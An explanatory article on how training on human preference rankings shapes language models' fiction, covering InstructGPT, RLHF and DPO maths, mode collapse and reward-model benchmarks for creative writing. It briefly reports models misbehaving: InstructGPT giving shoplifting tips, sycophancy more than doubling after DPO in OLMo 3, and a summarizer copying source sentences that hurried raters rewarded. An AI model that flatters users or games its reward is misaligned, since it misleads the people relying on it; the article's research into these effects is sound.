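# How training on human preferences affects fiction and other open-ended writing by language models

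## What is preference training, and how does fiction differ from an assistant's answer?

Preference training is a stage in making an AI assistant. Developers collect several answers to the same request, have people or another AI model judge which are better, and adjust the language model to produce more text like the preferred answers. The judges often consider honesty and harmlessness as well as usefulness. Together with the other training steps, preference training turns a program that only continues text into one that does what a user asks.

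People also use these assistants to write stories, poems and scripts, where a narrator may lie to the reader and a good ending may leave the main question open. Whether the training changes such writing depends on what each stage rewards, which is easiest to see by following one request through every stage.

### One request, from base model to assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of assistant models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. One sample prompt in the paper is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home.

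GPT-3 was a base model, which means OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. A base model treats the bear prompt as text to continue, and on the web a writing assignment often appears in a list of writing assignments. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3 was asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. It produced three more story prompts, one of them about a schoolchild with an imaginary friend. InstructGPT, given the same request, wrote the story. A base model can write fiction too, but it needs a different cue, such as the opening sentence of a story.

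Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removes the need for that cue. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. After this step, the model responds to the bear prompt with a bear story. But it learned to respond by imitating the contractors, whose examples were mostly very short. For prompts the contractors wrote themselves, half of the example answers were 18 tokens or fewer, about one sentence, so few can have been long stories. SFT can therefore change a model's fiction before anyone ranks its outputs.

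For each prompt, a contractor then ranked between four and nine outputs. Suppose one bear story leaves out the seal, in another the bear goes home happy, and in a third she is stranded on the beach. Ranking them yields a set of pairs, each with a winner and a loser. OpenAI used such pairs to train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. InstructGPT then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to raise the score. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To limit how far InstructGPT drifted from the SFT version, a KL penalty reduced the score as the model's output probabilities moved away from that version's.

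RLHF's effect on the bear story is harder to see than SFT's, because the model could already write one after SFT. RLHF makes the model more likely to write stories that resemble the responses raters preferred. Across all kinds of request, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and in the rest the preferred response depended on who was rating.

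Many developers now train without the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, with a reference model as the baseline. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows how DPO follows from the same objective as RLHF.

The Allen Institute for AI's openly published OLMo models are a more recent example of how the steps fit together. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a recipe, first used for the institute's Tülu 3 models, of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing the result of a calculation with the known solution, and the model earns a reward if the answer passes. A program could check that the bear story stays under 300 words, but not whether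 the friendship with the seal is worth reading about. RLVR on checkable tasks therefore does little to train story quality directly, although it does change the same network that writes the story.

In OLMo 3, "preference" also differs somewhat from its everyday meaning, because much of what the model learns to "prefer" is what a stronger model wrote or what another AI model liked. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents DPO mainly as a way to make the model more capable. Its developers pair a decent answer with a deliberately worse one because they believe the gap between the two matters more than the quality of either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the data into 125,000 pairs in which a heuristic determines the preferred answer, another 125,000 in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse answers from the output of 23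 open models, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations.

Training on such data can have effects that nobody ranked for. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, the rate of sycophancy (unwarranted agreement with the user) more than doubled after DPO and remained elevated through RLVR, even though the paper describes the training data as neutral. Preference pairs with little or no fiction could likewise change how a model writes fiction. Researchers can test this because the institute releases the model at each stage. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR versions of one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue the same human-written short stories.

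### How honesty and harmlessness get into the rankings

The usual vocabulary for describing a good assistant comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". In their account, an honest assistant gives accurate information, expresses the right amount of uncertainty, and does not misrepresent its abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory output and refuses to help with dangerous acts.

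Their appendix describes honesty as a relationship in which the assistant tries to give particular humans accurate information and not to deceive them. A footnote adds that stating only true claims and not causing false beliefs are separate conditions, which can conflict. Fiction commonly meets the second without the first, since a novel is full of false sentences but normally deceives nobody. Other wordings of the criterion fit fiction less well. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises it as including a rule that the AI should not feign mental states or give first-person reports of subjective experience. A story narrated by a bear who feels cold and guilty does both. The rule makes sense for an assistant speaking as itself, and causes problems only if a rater or a model mistakes a narrator's words for the assistant's own.

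OpenAI applied these ideas to the rankings through written instructions to raters. Ouyang and colleagues print a long extract from the version used for their final evaluations. Its first example of a task is a story about a wise frog, so stories fell under the same criteria as everything else. Truthful output contains accurate information and does not mislead the user. Harmless output has no sexual or violent content unless the user asked for it. The extract comes closest to discussing invention in a remark under helpfulness that an email to Socrates may make up a context. For borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant", which is a sensible test for a question about a refund but an odd one for a poem.

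When contractors labelled InstructGPT's training data, however, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They switched to the order in these instructions only for the final evaluations. The trained model reflected the earlier order, and when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave a paragraph of tips.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected separate preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help with any text-based task and chose the "more helpful and honest" of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which training then treated as the worse one. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide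 what these terms meant. A reward model trained on only one of the collections tended to pick the wrong answer on the other, scoring much worse than chance, while reward models trained on a mixture handled both. The resulting assistant answered the grocery-store question by saying that it could not provide the information and was "just a chatbot".

Harmlessness had its own dataset, while honesty appeared only as one word in the question about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not focus on honesty explicitly, because they expected other techniques to teach it better. These early models therefore received little "honesty training", which weakens any claim that it changed their fiction.

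Written rules then partly replaced human judgment about harm. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a language model compare pairs of answers for harmlessness, using one principle drawn at random from a list of 16 for each comparison. People still judged helpfulness. With this method, whether a menacing speech in a story counts as harm depends on how the principle is worded and how the model interprets it.

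### The early experiment on passages from books

Three years before InstructGPT, OpenAI tried preference training on fiction. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, and trained it further on a collection of books. They then gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens to continue. Raters saw four continuations, each about a sentence long, and picked the most positive and happy one in one version of the experiment and the most vividly descriptive one in the other.

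About 5,000 such choices were enough for raters to prefer the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station in a district where the villagers are terrified of some men. In the original model's continuations, they introduce themselves or ask for an officer. In the three printed continuations from the model trained for happiness, the constable turns to them with a smile, stands up smiling and "obviously pleased to see them", or smiles and waves them in with twinkling eyes.

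The model was doing what the raters had asked for, but nobody was judging whether a beaming constable suits a scene about frightened villagers. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, and used the human choices only for style. The instructions also told raters to combine the moods of the characters, the narrator and the events into one overall judgment, so a gloomy character would have counted against a comic story.

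Raters also had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if they were cheerful. When a programming error flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, the model learned to produce sexually explicit text regardless of the excerpt, because raters had rated such text lowest.

Even with such narrow questions, people often disagreed. Two raters agreed on which of four continuations was happiest only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time.

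In the same paper's other experiment, on summarizing news articles and Reddit posts, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source after 60,000 comparisons. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones by wide margins, but the researchers thought the human summaries were better. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that raters favored copying because they wanted to work fast and copied text is quick to check for accuracy. InstructGPT was trained with the same method three years later, but its raters judged overall quality as an answer to a request. That much broader question left far more to each rater's idea of a good answer.

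### Who is speaking in a story

When an assistant tells a user that a medicine is safe, it is making a claim that is true or false. In a story, several parties stand between the writer and the sentence. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) uses a scheme from the literary theorist Seymour Chatman that separates the real author, who wrote the text, from the implied author, the personality a reader infers from it, the narrator, who tells the story, and the characters within that story. A gentle writer can produce a book with a cruel implied author and a foolish narrator. If a character says that seals are the souls of drowned sailors, the real author, the implied author and the narrator have not asserted it.

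With a language model the scheme gets an extra complication, since the assistant is itself something like a character. Askell and colleagues found that they could get assistant-like behaviour out of a base model simply by starting its input with 14 fictional conversations between a person and a helpful AI. Preference training then rewards that character's manners, and they can leak into the creative work. Given the prompt "Write a short poem about a wise frog", the assistant that Bai and colleagues trained began with "Here is a short poem I can write about a wise frog". That line belongs to the assistant. The frog of the poem then "teaches us lessons of life", and it is less obvious whose taste that is. (InstructGPT's poem on the same prompt skips the introduction but is just as respectful of the frog's wisdom, so a single pair of samples settles little.)

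Fiction also differs in how many answers are good. A model should give the same answer every time it is asked who was president of the United States in 1955, because only one is correct. But the bear prompt has an enormous number of good answers, so a model that always writes the same story fails its users as a group, even if each of them is content. Ranking handles this poorly. OpenAI's raters could declare a tie, but a tie only records that two stories are equally good and doesn't train the model to keep producing both.

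Two literary devices put particular strain on an assistant's habits. An unreliable narrator is one whose account the reader has reason to doubt. Suppose the bear tells her own story:

> I took the seal's fish to keep them fresh for her. She was asleep and would have thanked me. By the time she woke there was, sadly, nothing left to keep.

The bear who narrates the passage presents her theft as a favour, and the implied author lets the reader see through her. Her individual sentences misstate her motives, but a careful reader of the whole passage isn't misled. Correcting it to "I stole the fish, which was wrong" would make the bear more truthful but ruin the joke.

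Ambiguity is a text's deliberate support for more than one reading of its events, motives or morals. Suppose that the bear has gone home and winter has come:

> She had not eaten for nine days when she heard barking under the ice of the lake, a hundred miles from the sea. She knew that voice. She walked out towards it.

If the story stops there, the seal may have come to find her friend, or the starving bear may be imagining the voice. The familiar voice supports the first reading, and the hunger and the distance from the sea support the second. The ending is ambiguous because the reader has evidence for both readings. If the writer had forgotten to mention what the bear heard, it would be vague, because the reader would have nothing to weigh.

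The same openness is usually a fault in an assistant's answer. In its instructions to raters, OpenAI uses the example question of why Hillary Clinton went to jail and warns against the reply "It's not totally clear", because a truthful answer has to reject the premise that she did. A rater who judges the story of the bear on the ice the same way has a reason to prefer a version in which the seal climbs out and explains how she got there.

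## What does training on preference rankings optimise for?

The story of the bear on the ice can have an open ending, where she walks towards the voice, or a closed one, where the seal climbs out and explains herself. Suppose a model writes the two endings equally often, and 55% of raters prefer the closed one. According to the standard theory of preference training, with typical settings, the trained model will write the closed ending 88% of the time or more, rather than matching the raters' 55%. The exact number depends mainly on β, the weight on the KL penalty.

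### From choices to scores

Raters produce pairs with a winner and a loser, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt has a hidden score $r(y)$, and that the probability of a rater choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

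The odds of $y_1$ winning are therefore $e$ raised to the gap between the scores. Equal scores give an even split, a gap of 0.2 gives 55%, and a gap of 1.39 gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Developers fit the reward model by making the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only the gaps between scores.

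The model puts all answers on one scale, but people's choices don't always fit one. Raheja and Pochhi point out that preferences can run in a circle when different qualities decide different comparisons. A rater might prefer a funny story to a sad one, the sad one to a frightening one, and the frightening one to the funny one, and no set of scores fits all three choices. Pairwise choices also don't show who disagrees with whom. If a closed ending wins 80% of comparisons with an open one, the gap between their scores is the same whether every rater picks the closed ending four times in five or a fifth of the raters always pick the open one. For fiction, this loses useful information, because in the second case open endings have a steady minority audience.

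### The objective and its optimum

Once every answer has a score, RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the answers the trained model writes. The KL term compares the trained model $\pi$ with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT version, by averaging $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the answers $y$ that the trained model writes. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model rarely writes.

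There is an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines to find. Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. Putting this in place of $r(y)$ above makes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves

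$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first part is the same for every $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and considers it more helpful to think of the procedure as matching a target distribution than as maximising reward.

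The target probability of each answer is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one answer scores one point higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities is multiplied by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β.

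### Why DPO aims at the same optimum

DPO has no reward model, but it starts from the same equation for $r(y)$. In the Bradley-Terry formula only the gap between two scores counts, and the awkward term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out. The probability of a rater choosing the winner $y_w$ over the loser $y_l$ can then be written with nothing but the probabilities of the two language models. DPO trains the model to make the raters' choices probable, by minimising

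$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function in the Bradley-Terry formula. With a perfect fit and enough data, the result is the same $\pi^*$ that RLHF aims for.

The two methods can still produce different models. Raheja and Pochhi note that in DPO the KL constraint holds only at the optimum, so nothing actively keeps the model near the reference before it gets there. DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, and its guarantee requires those answers to cover everything the model might write. RLHF can work with less coverage, because the model generates new answers during training and the reward model scores them. A preference dataset with very few stories falls far short of covering the stories a model could write.

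### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worked out what this optimum does when raters disagree, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share $p$ of raters prefer the first of two possible answers, the gap in scores is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$. Dividing the gap by β and exponentiating it raises those odds to the power $1/\beta$. If 80% of raters prefer the closed ending, the odds are 4 to 1. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, they become $4^{10}$, a little over a million to one, so the model produces the closed ending about 99.9999% of the time.

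A slight preference of 55% means odds of 1.22 to 1. The tenth power of 1.22 is about 7.4, which corresponds to 88%, the figure from the start of this section. The table shows how often the optimal model would write the closed ending at three values of β, again starting from an even split.

| Raters who prefer the closed ending | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
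| 55% | 55% | 88% | more than 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | more than 99.9999% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, a preference so slight that a survey could easily miss it is enough to remove one of two endings almost entirely. Similarly, they argue that the optimal model would use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if raters hardly cared which one it used.

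Some of this amplification is useful. If 80% of raters recognise the correct date of a battle, users want the model to give that date every time, not 80% of the time. Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37% in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, much of it probably random error, and they accept that favouring the majority reduces this noise, much as a vote would. But the Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish a mistake about a date from a difference in taste about an ending, so it treats both the same way.

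The result also depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose the reference model writes the closed ending only 1% of the time and β is 0.1. An 80% preference for that ending still raises its probability to 99.99%, but a 55% preference raises it only to about 7%. Weak preferences therefore mostly reinforce what the model already does often, and raters must strongly prefer an unusual kind of story for it to become common.

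### When raters prefer the familiar

Training as described so far multiplies the probabilities of answers with exactly equal scores by the same factor, so these answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If raters gave two excellent but very different bear stories the same score, the trained model would go on writing both.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that equally good answers don't get equal scores, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias, and model it by splitting the reward into parts:

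$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, and $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ stands in for how typical it is, on the reasoning that a base model trained on enormous amounts of text gives conventional sentences a higher probability. The weight α measures how much raters care about typicality. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

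$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same for all, so their relative probabilities depend only on the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ. Suppose the base model gives three equally good openings for the bear story probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so that γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to about 78%, 17% and 5%. The most conventional opening goes from half of the stories to more than three quarters, although it is no better than the others.

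To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than a response one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

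The same tendency appeared in four other preference datasets, where the preferred response was more probable under the base model in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. GPT-4 rated the responses in one of the four datasets, so the tendency may not be limited to human raters.

This is decent evidence that typical answers win more often, but weaker evidence that raters reward typicality for its own sake. One of two equally correct answers can still be clearer or more complete, and such answers may well be more probable under a base model too. The estimate of α would then partly reflect quality. Correctness is also a very poor measure of how good a story is, so these pairs can't show how strong the bias is in fiction.

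The size of the effect is even harder to estimate, because α and β have to be in the same units, and here they aren't. The measured α of 0.57 is on the scale of the HelpSteer comparisons, while β is on the scale of whichever reward model a developer trains with. Combining that α with a β of 0.1 would give a γ of 6.7 and raise the most common of the three openings to about 97%, but the mismatch in units makes those figures unreliable.

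There is also a mismatch because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the *average* log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula for the optimum uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of about 0.003 on the total. With β at 0.1, γ is then about 1.03, which would barely change the probabilities of the three openings. Neither 6.7 nor 1.03 is an estimate of what happens in a real training run, but the gap between them shows that the HelpSteer result supports the direction of the effect without establishing its strength.

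The simple exponent also depends on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ being the same model in the typicality term and the KL penalty. The typicality term uses a base model to measure how conventional a text is, while the KL penalty usually uses the SFT model. When the two differ, typicality bias pulls the SFT model towards text to which the base model assigns high probability, which isn't quite the same as sharpening the SFT model's own distribution.

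### A reward for one story at a time

A model that writes a thousand different bear stories, each scoring 9, gets the same average reward as a model that writes one story scoring 9 and repeats it a thousand times. This is because the reward, $r(y)$, depends only on the answer being scored and not on what else the model writes. Dymetman makes the same observation about pass-or-fail rewards, where a model that always gives one correct answer scores as well as a model that spreads its probability over all the correct ones.

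Better raters wouldn't fix this lack of variety. OpenAI's contractors saw several outputs side by side, so a contractor might have noticed that every bear was called Bruno. But they could only respond by ranking some of those stories lower, and the reward model then scored each new story separately.

The KL penalty is the only part of the objective that depends on the whole range of a model's answers, and it rewards closeness to the reference model, not variety. It helps to preserve whatever the reference model writes, whether that is a variety of stories or the one standard bear story left after SFT. Raheja and Pochhi list overly strong KL penalties as a cause of mode collapse, which fits the formula only if SFT has already removed the variety. Otherwise, a stronger penalty (a larger β) keeps more of the reference model's variety.

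By contrast, *MaD-RL* (2026) describes a reward that depends on many answers at once. The method samples repeatedly, counts how often each answer occurs, and compares those frequencies with a known target. This works when answers can be counted and somebody knows the right proportions, but stories almost never repeat word for word, and nobody knows what share of bear stories should end on the ice.

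### Is collapse built into the target?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same optimum and concludes that a model may collapse because it was trained well. Linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so with a small β, such as 0.001, the target is effectively a single solution. When answers have equal rewards, as they often do in RLVR, they keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. Lowering β therefore doesn't make a good but rare answer more likely relative to equally rewarded common ones. A better training algorithm would only bring the model closer to this target.

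GX-Chen and colleagues agree with Slocum and colleagues on the arithmetic but not on what to blame. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because its single weight β controls both how closely the model follows the reference and how much variety it keeps. GX-Chen and colleagues blame the combination of reward, reference model, and type and strength of penalty. This second explanation seems better, because removing the penalty would reduce variety further. The best strategy would then be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Typicality bias also fits the second explanation, as one reason why the rewards are unequal.

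*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could give. This looks like the opposite result, but the formula is the same and the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. The theorem holds even if an open ending appears only once in a million stories, in which case a reader would in practice never see it.

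The formula also does not make narrowing inevitable. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a suitable reward makes the optimum match a chosen target distribution exactly, even one with two separate clusters of answers. The reward must be β times the logarithm of the ratio of the target probability to the reference probability, which gives higher scores to answers the reference model produces too rarely.

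Such rewards are small. Suppose that human writers' odds of choosing an open ending over a closed one are four times the model's. With β at 0.1, correcting this takes a score gap of 0.14, which corresponds to raters preferring the open ending in about 53% of comparisons. If they preferred it in 80%, the model would overshoot and write almost nothing else. Raters are asked which story is better, and there is no particular reason they would prefer the open ending exactly 53% of the time. Standard preference training uses how much people like a kind of story to set how often the model writes it, but how much people like it is not a measure of how often the model should write it.

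### Where real training departs from the optimum

All of this describes the end point of training, but a real run may stop early, get stuck or drift elsewhere. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, think the course of training matters more than its end point. They analyse training on expected reward alone, with no KL penalty. In their equation, the push on each answer is its current probability multiplied by its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average.

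Suppose a model writes one good ending 50% of the time, another good ending 30% of the time, and a bad ending 20% of the time, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good endings have an advantage of 0.2. Training pushes up each ending's probability according to that probability times the advantage, which is 0.10 for the more common good ending and 0.06 for the other. The more common one becomes even more likely relative to the other although it is no better, and the push on it gets stronger as its lead grows. In an experiment on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded peaks, a standard algorithm ended up with most of its probability on one of them.

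Sinha and colleagues overstate slightly when they call this outcome inevitable even when rewards are equal. By their own equation, if all three endings had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and training would not change their probabilities. They also say that a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure", but the optimum under that penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in the reference model's proportions, so a run that reached it would undo the drift. Their mechanism should matter most when β is tiny or zero, which isn't rare, since Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models recommends leaving the penalty out.

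Dymetman adds a problem that arises when a network can only approximate the target. In one example, there are five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate model is correct 93% of the time and keeps nearly the right balance among the three. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. On these numbers, once β falls below about 0.06, the second model scores higher under the full objective, including the KL penalty, so training will favour repetition over a slightly higher error rate.

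The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a more favourable account of the same tendency. Because the objective doesn't force the model to cover everything in the target distribution, training can move one kind of answer towards higher reward without disturbing the rest of what the model has learned. That may preserve the model's range across different tasks, but it does little to preserve the less popular of two endings to the same story.

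DPO and similar methods can also fail for reasons unrelated to taste. Their loss depends on the difference between the winner and the loser, so a change that affects both alike barely affects the loss. *ECHO* (2026) traces a collapse in vocabulary to a shift in the network's final internal state that preferred and rejected responses share. This shift eventually lifts one token above the tokens the base model would have predicted. The evidence covers 17 families of base models. The models still ranked unseen pairs well, so a developer who watched only ranking accuracy would have missed the problem. Across runs, better ranking accuracy even correlated with *worse* ratings from an external judge, with a correlation of −0.78.

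### Narrower than whose writing?

A trained model can be less varied than its base model and still be as varied as people are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by collision, the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and compares models with a human population. Before further training, three of the four small instruction-tuned models tested had collision rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate on survey questions. On programming tasks, the similarity between two solutions from the same model ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, so some models were more varied than the programmers.

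In the bear story example, whether preference training makes the model too repetitive depends on how varied human writers are. Two of the model's stories share an opening 38% of the time before preference training and 64% of the time after sharpening with γ at 3. If human writers given the same prompt chose the three openings 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, two of their stories would share an opening about 67% of the time. Training would then have brought the model close to the human level from a starting point that was too varied. If human writers chose the three openings equally often, the rate would be 33%, and the same training would have taken the model from slightly more repetitive than they are to nearly twice as repetitive.

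## What kind of writing do raters, reward models and AI judges prefer?

Preference training leads a model to write more of the kinds of story that win comparisons. Paid raters, a reward model or an AI judge (a language model that rates or compares pieces of writing) may pick the winners. Any of the three can be good enough to train a useful assistant even with little expertise in fiction.

### Can reward models recognise good writing?

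Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Both texts in a pair respond to the same request, and neither has serious errors of grammar or fact. Their lengths are also meant to be similar, so they should differ only in creativity, style or emotional effect. The eight genres include fiction, poetry, scripts, role-playing and humour, but also non-fiction, advertising and functional documents such as meeting minutes.

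Twenty language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, each wrote five responses to every request. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of these for bad grammar, factual inconsistency or ignoring the request. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, then scored responses from 0 to 3. A score of 1 meant formulaic, 2 meant competent but predictable, and 3 meant good enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark only if the scores differed by at least one point, at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner, and the lengths were not too far apart. The two responses in a pair were therefore not very close in rated quality. In English, the median winner scored 3 and the median loser scored 2.

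The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each type of model picked the annotators' winner. Every model has one score for English and one for Chinese.

| Type of model | Average | Lowest score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reward models (4) | 52.7% | 46.8% | 62.6% |
| Reward models that reason before scoring (3) | about 65% | 50.3% | 81.8% |
| AI judges (14) | 53.9% | 42.0% | 68.7% |

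Guessing would score 50%. By comparison, reward models can reach 95% on RewardBench, an older test that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models have mostly learned to detect errors, and have little basis for choosing between responses without them.

That fits the numbers, but four reward models are a small sample, and one of them, Nvidia's AceMath, was built for mathematics. Two of the four also have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake, though leaving one of them out only raises the average to 53.5%. Despite the low average, RM-Mistral-7B was right on 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs, far more often than guessing would explain.

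The result for reward models that reason before scoring is less impressive than the paper's abstract suggests. The headline figure, 81.8%, is the best model's score in English, not the average for these models. Another model of the same size that also writes out its reasoning first scored 56.8%. AI judges with extra reasoning abilities did no better than the other AI judges.

Ying and colleagues also stress how much each model's accuracy varies by genre, but some of this variation is probably noise. The most extreme score for a standard reward model is AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only 11 pairs and that AceMath got two right. Random guessing would score that low about once in 30 attempts. The results for English scripts are more puzzling, because 13 of the 14 AI judges scored below 50%.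 There seem to be only about 23 pairs in that genre, but the judges may share a preference in scripts that the annotators don't have.

The annotators' guidelines favour some kinds of fiction over others, because annotators must judge whether the expression is "clear and unambiguous" and whether a narrative has a clear beginning, development, climax and conclusion. They also give credit for originality and surprise, but the story of the bear on the ice could still lose marks for clarity and structure. Even a reward model that always agreed with these annotators might therefore prefer the closed ending.

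### Reddit votes as a measure of quality

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) got much better results from standard reward models by training them on pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. The story with more votes in each pair counts as the better one. The training set has 43,827 pairs, and the test set has 2,480 newer ones.

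Votes depend on posting time as well as quality, because earlier stories have longer to collect them. Fein and colleagues therefore used only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. They also required at least 10 votes for each story and a clear gap in votes between the two, and they balanced the pairs by length. This filtering made a large difference. A small reward model trained on pairs chosen without regard to posting time levelled off at 65% accuracy, despite having many times more data.

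With the cleaned data, the best reward models picked the more popular story 78% of the time. The strongest AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73% without special training, and small open models scored 56% to 60%. So the standard design can learn a literary preference from training data that contain one, and is therefore less likely to have caused the poor results on WritingPreferenceBench. Reasoning didn't help here either. When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model to write out its reasons first, its accuracy fell to 72%.

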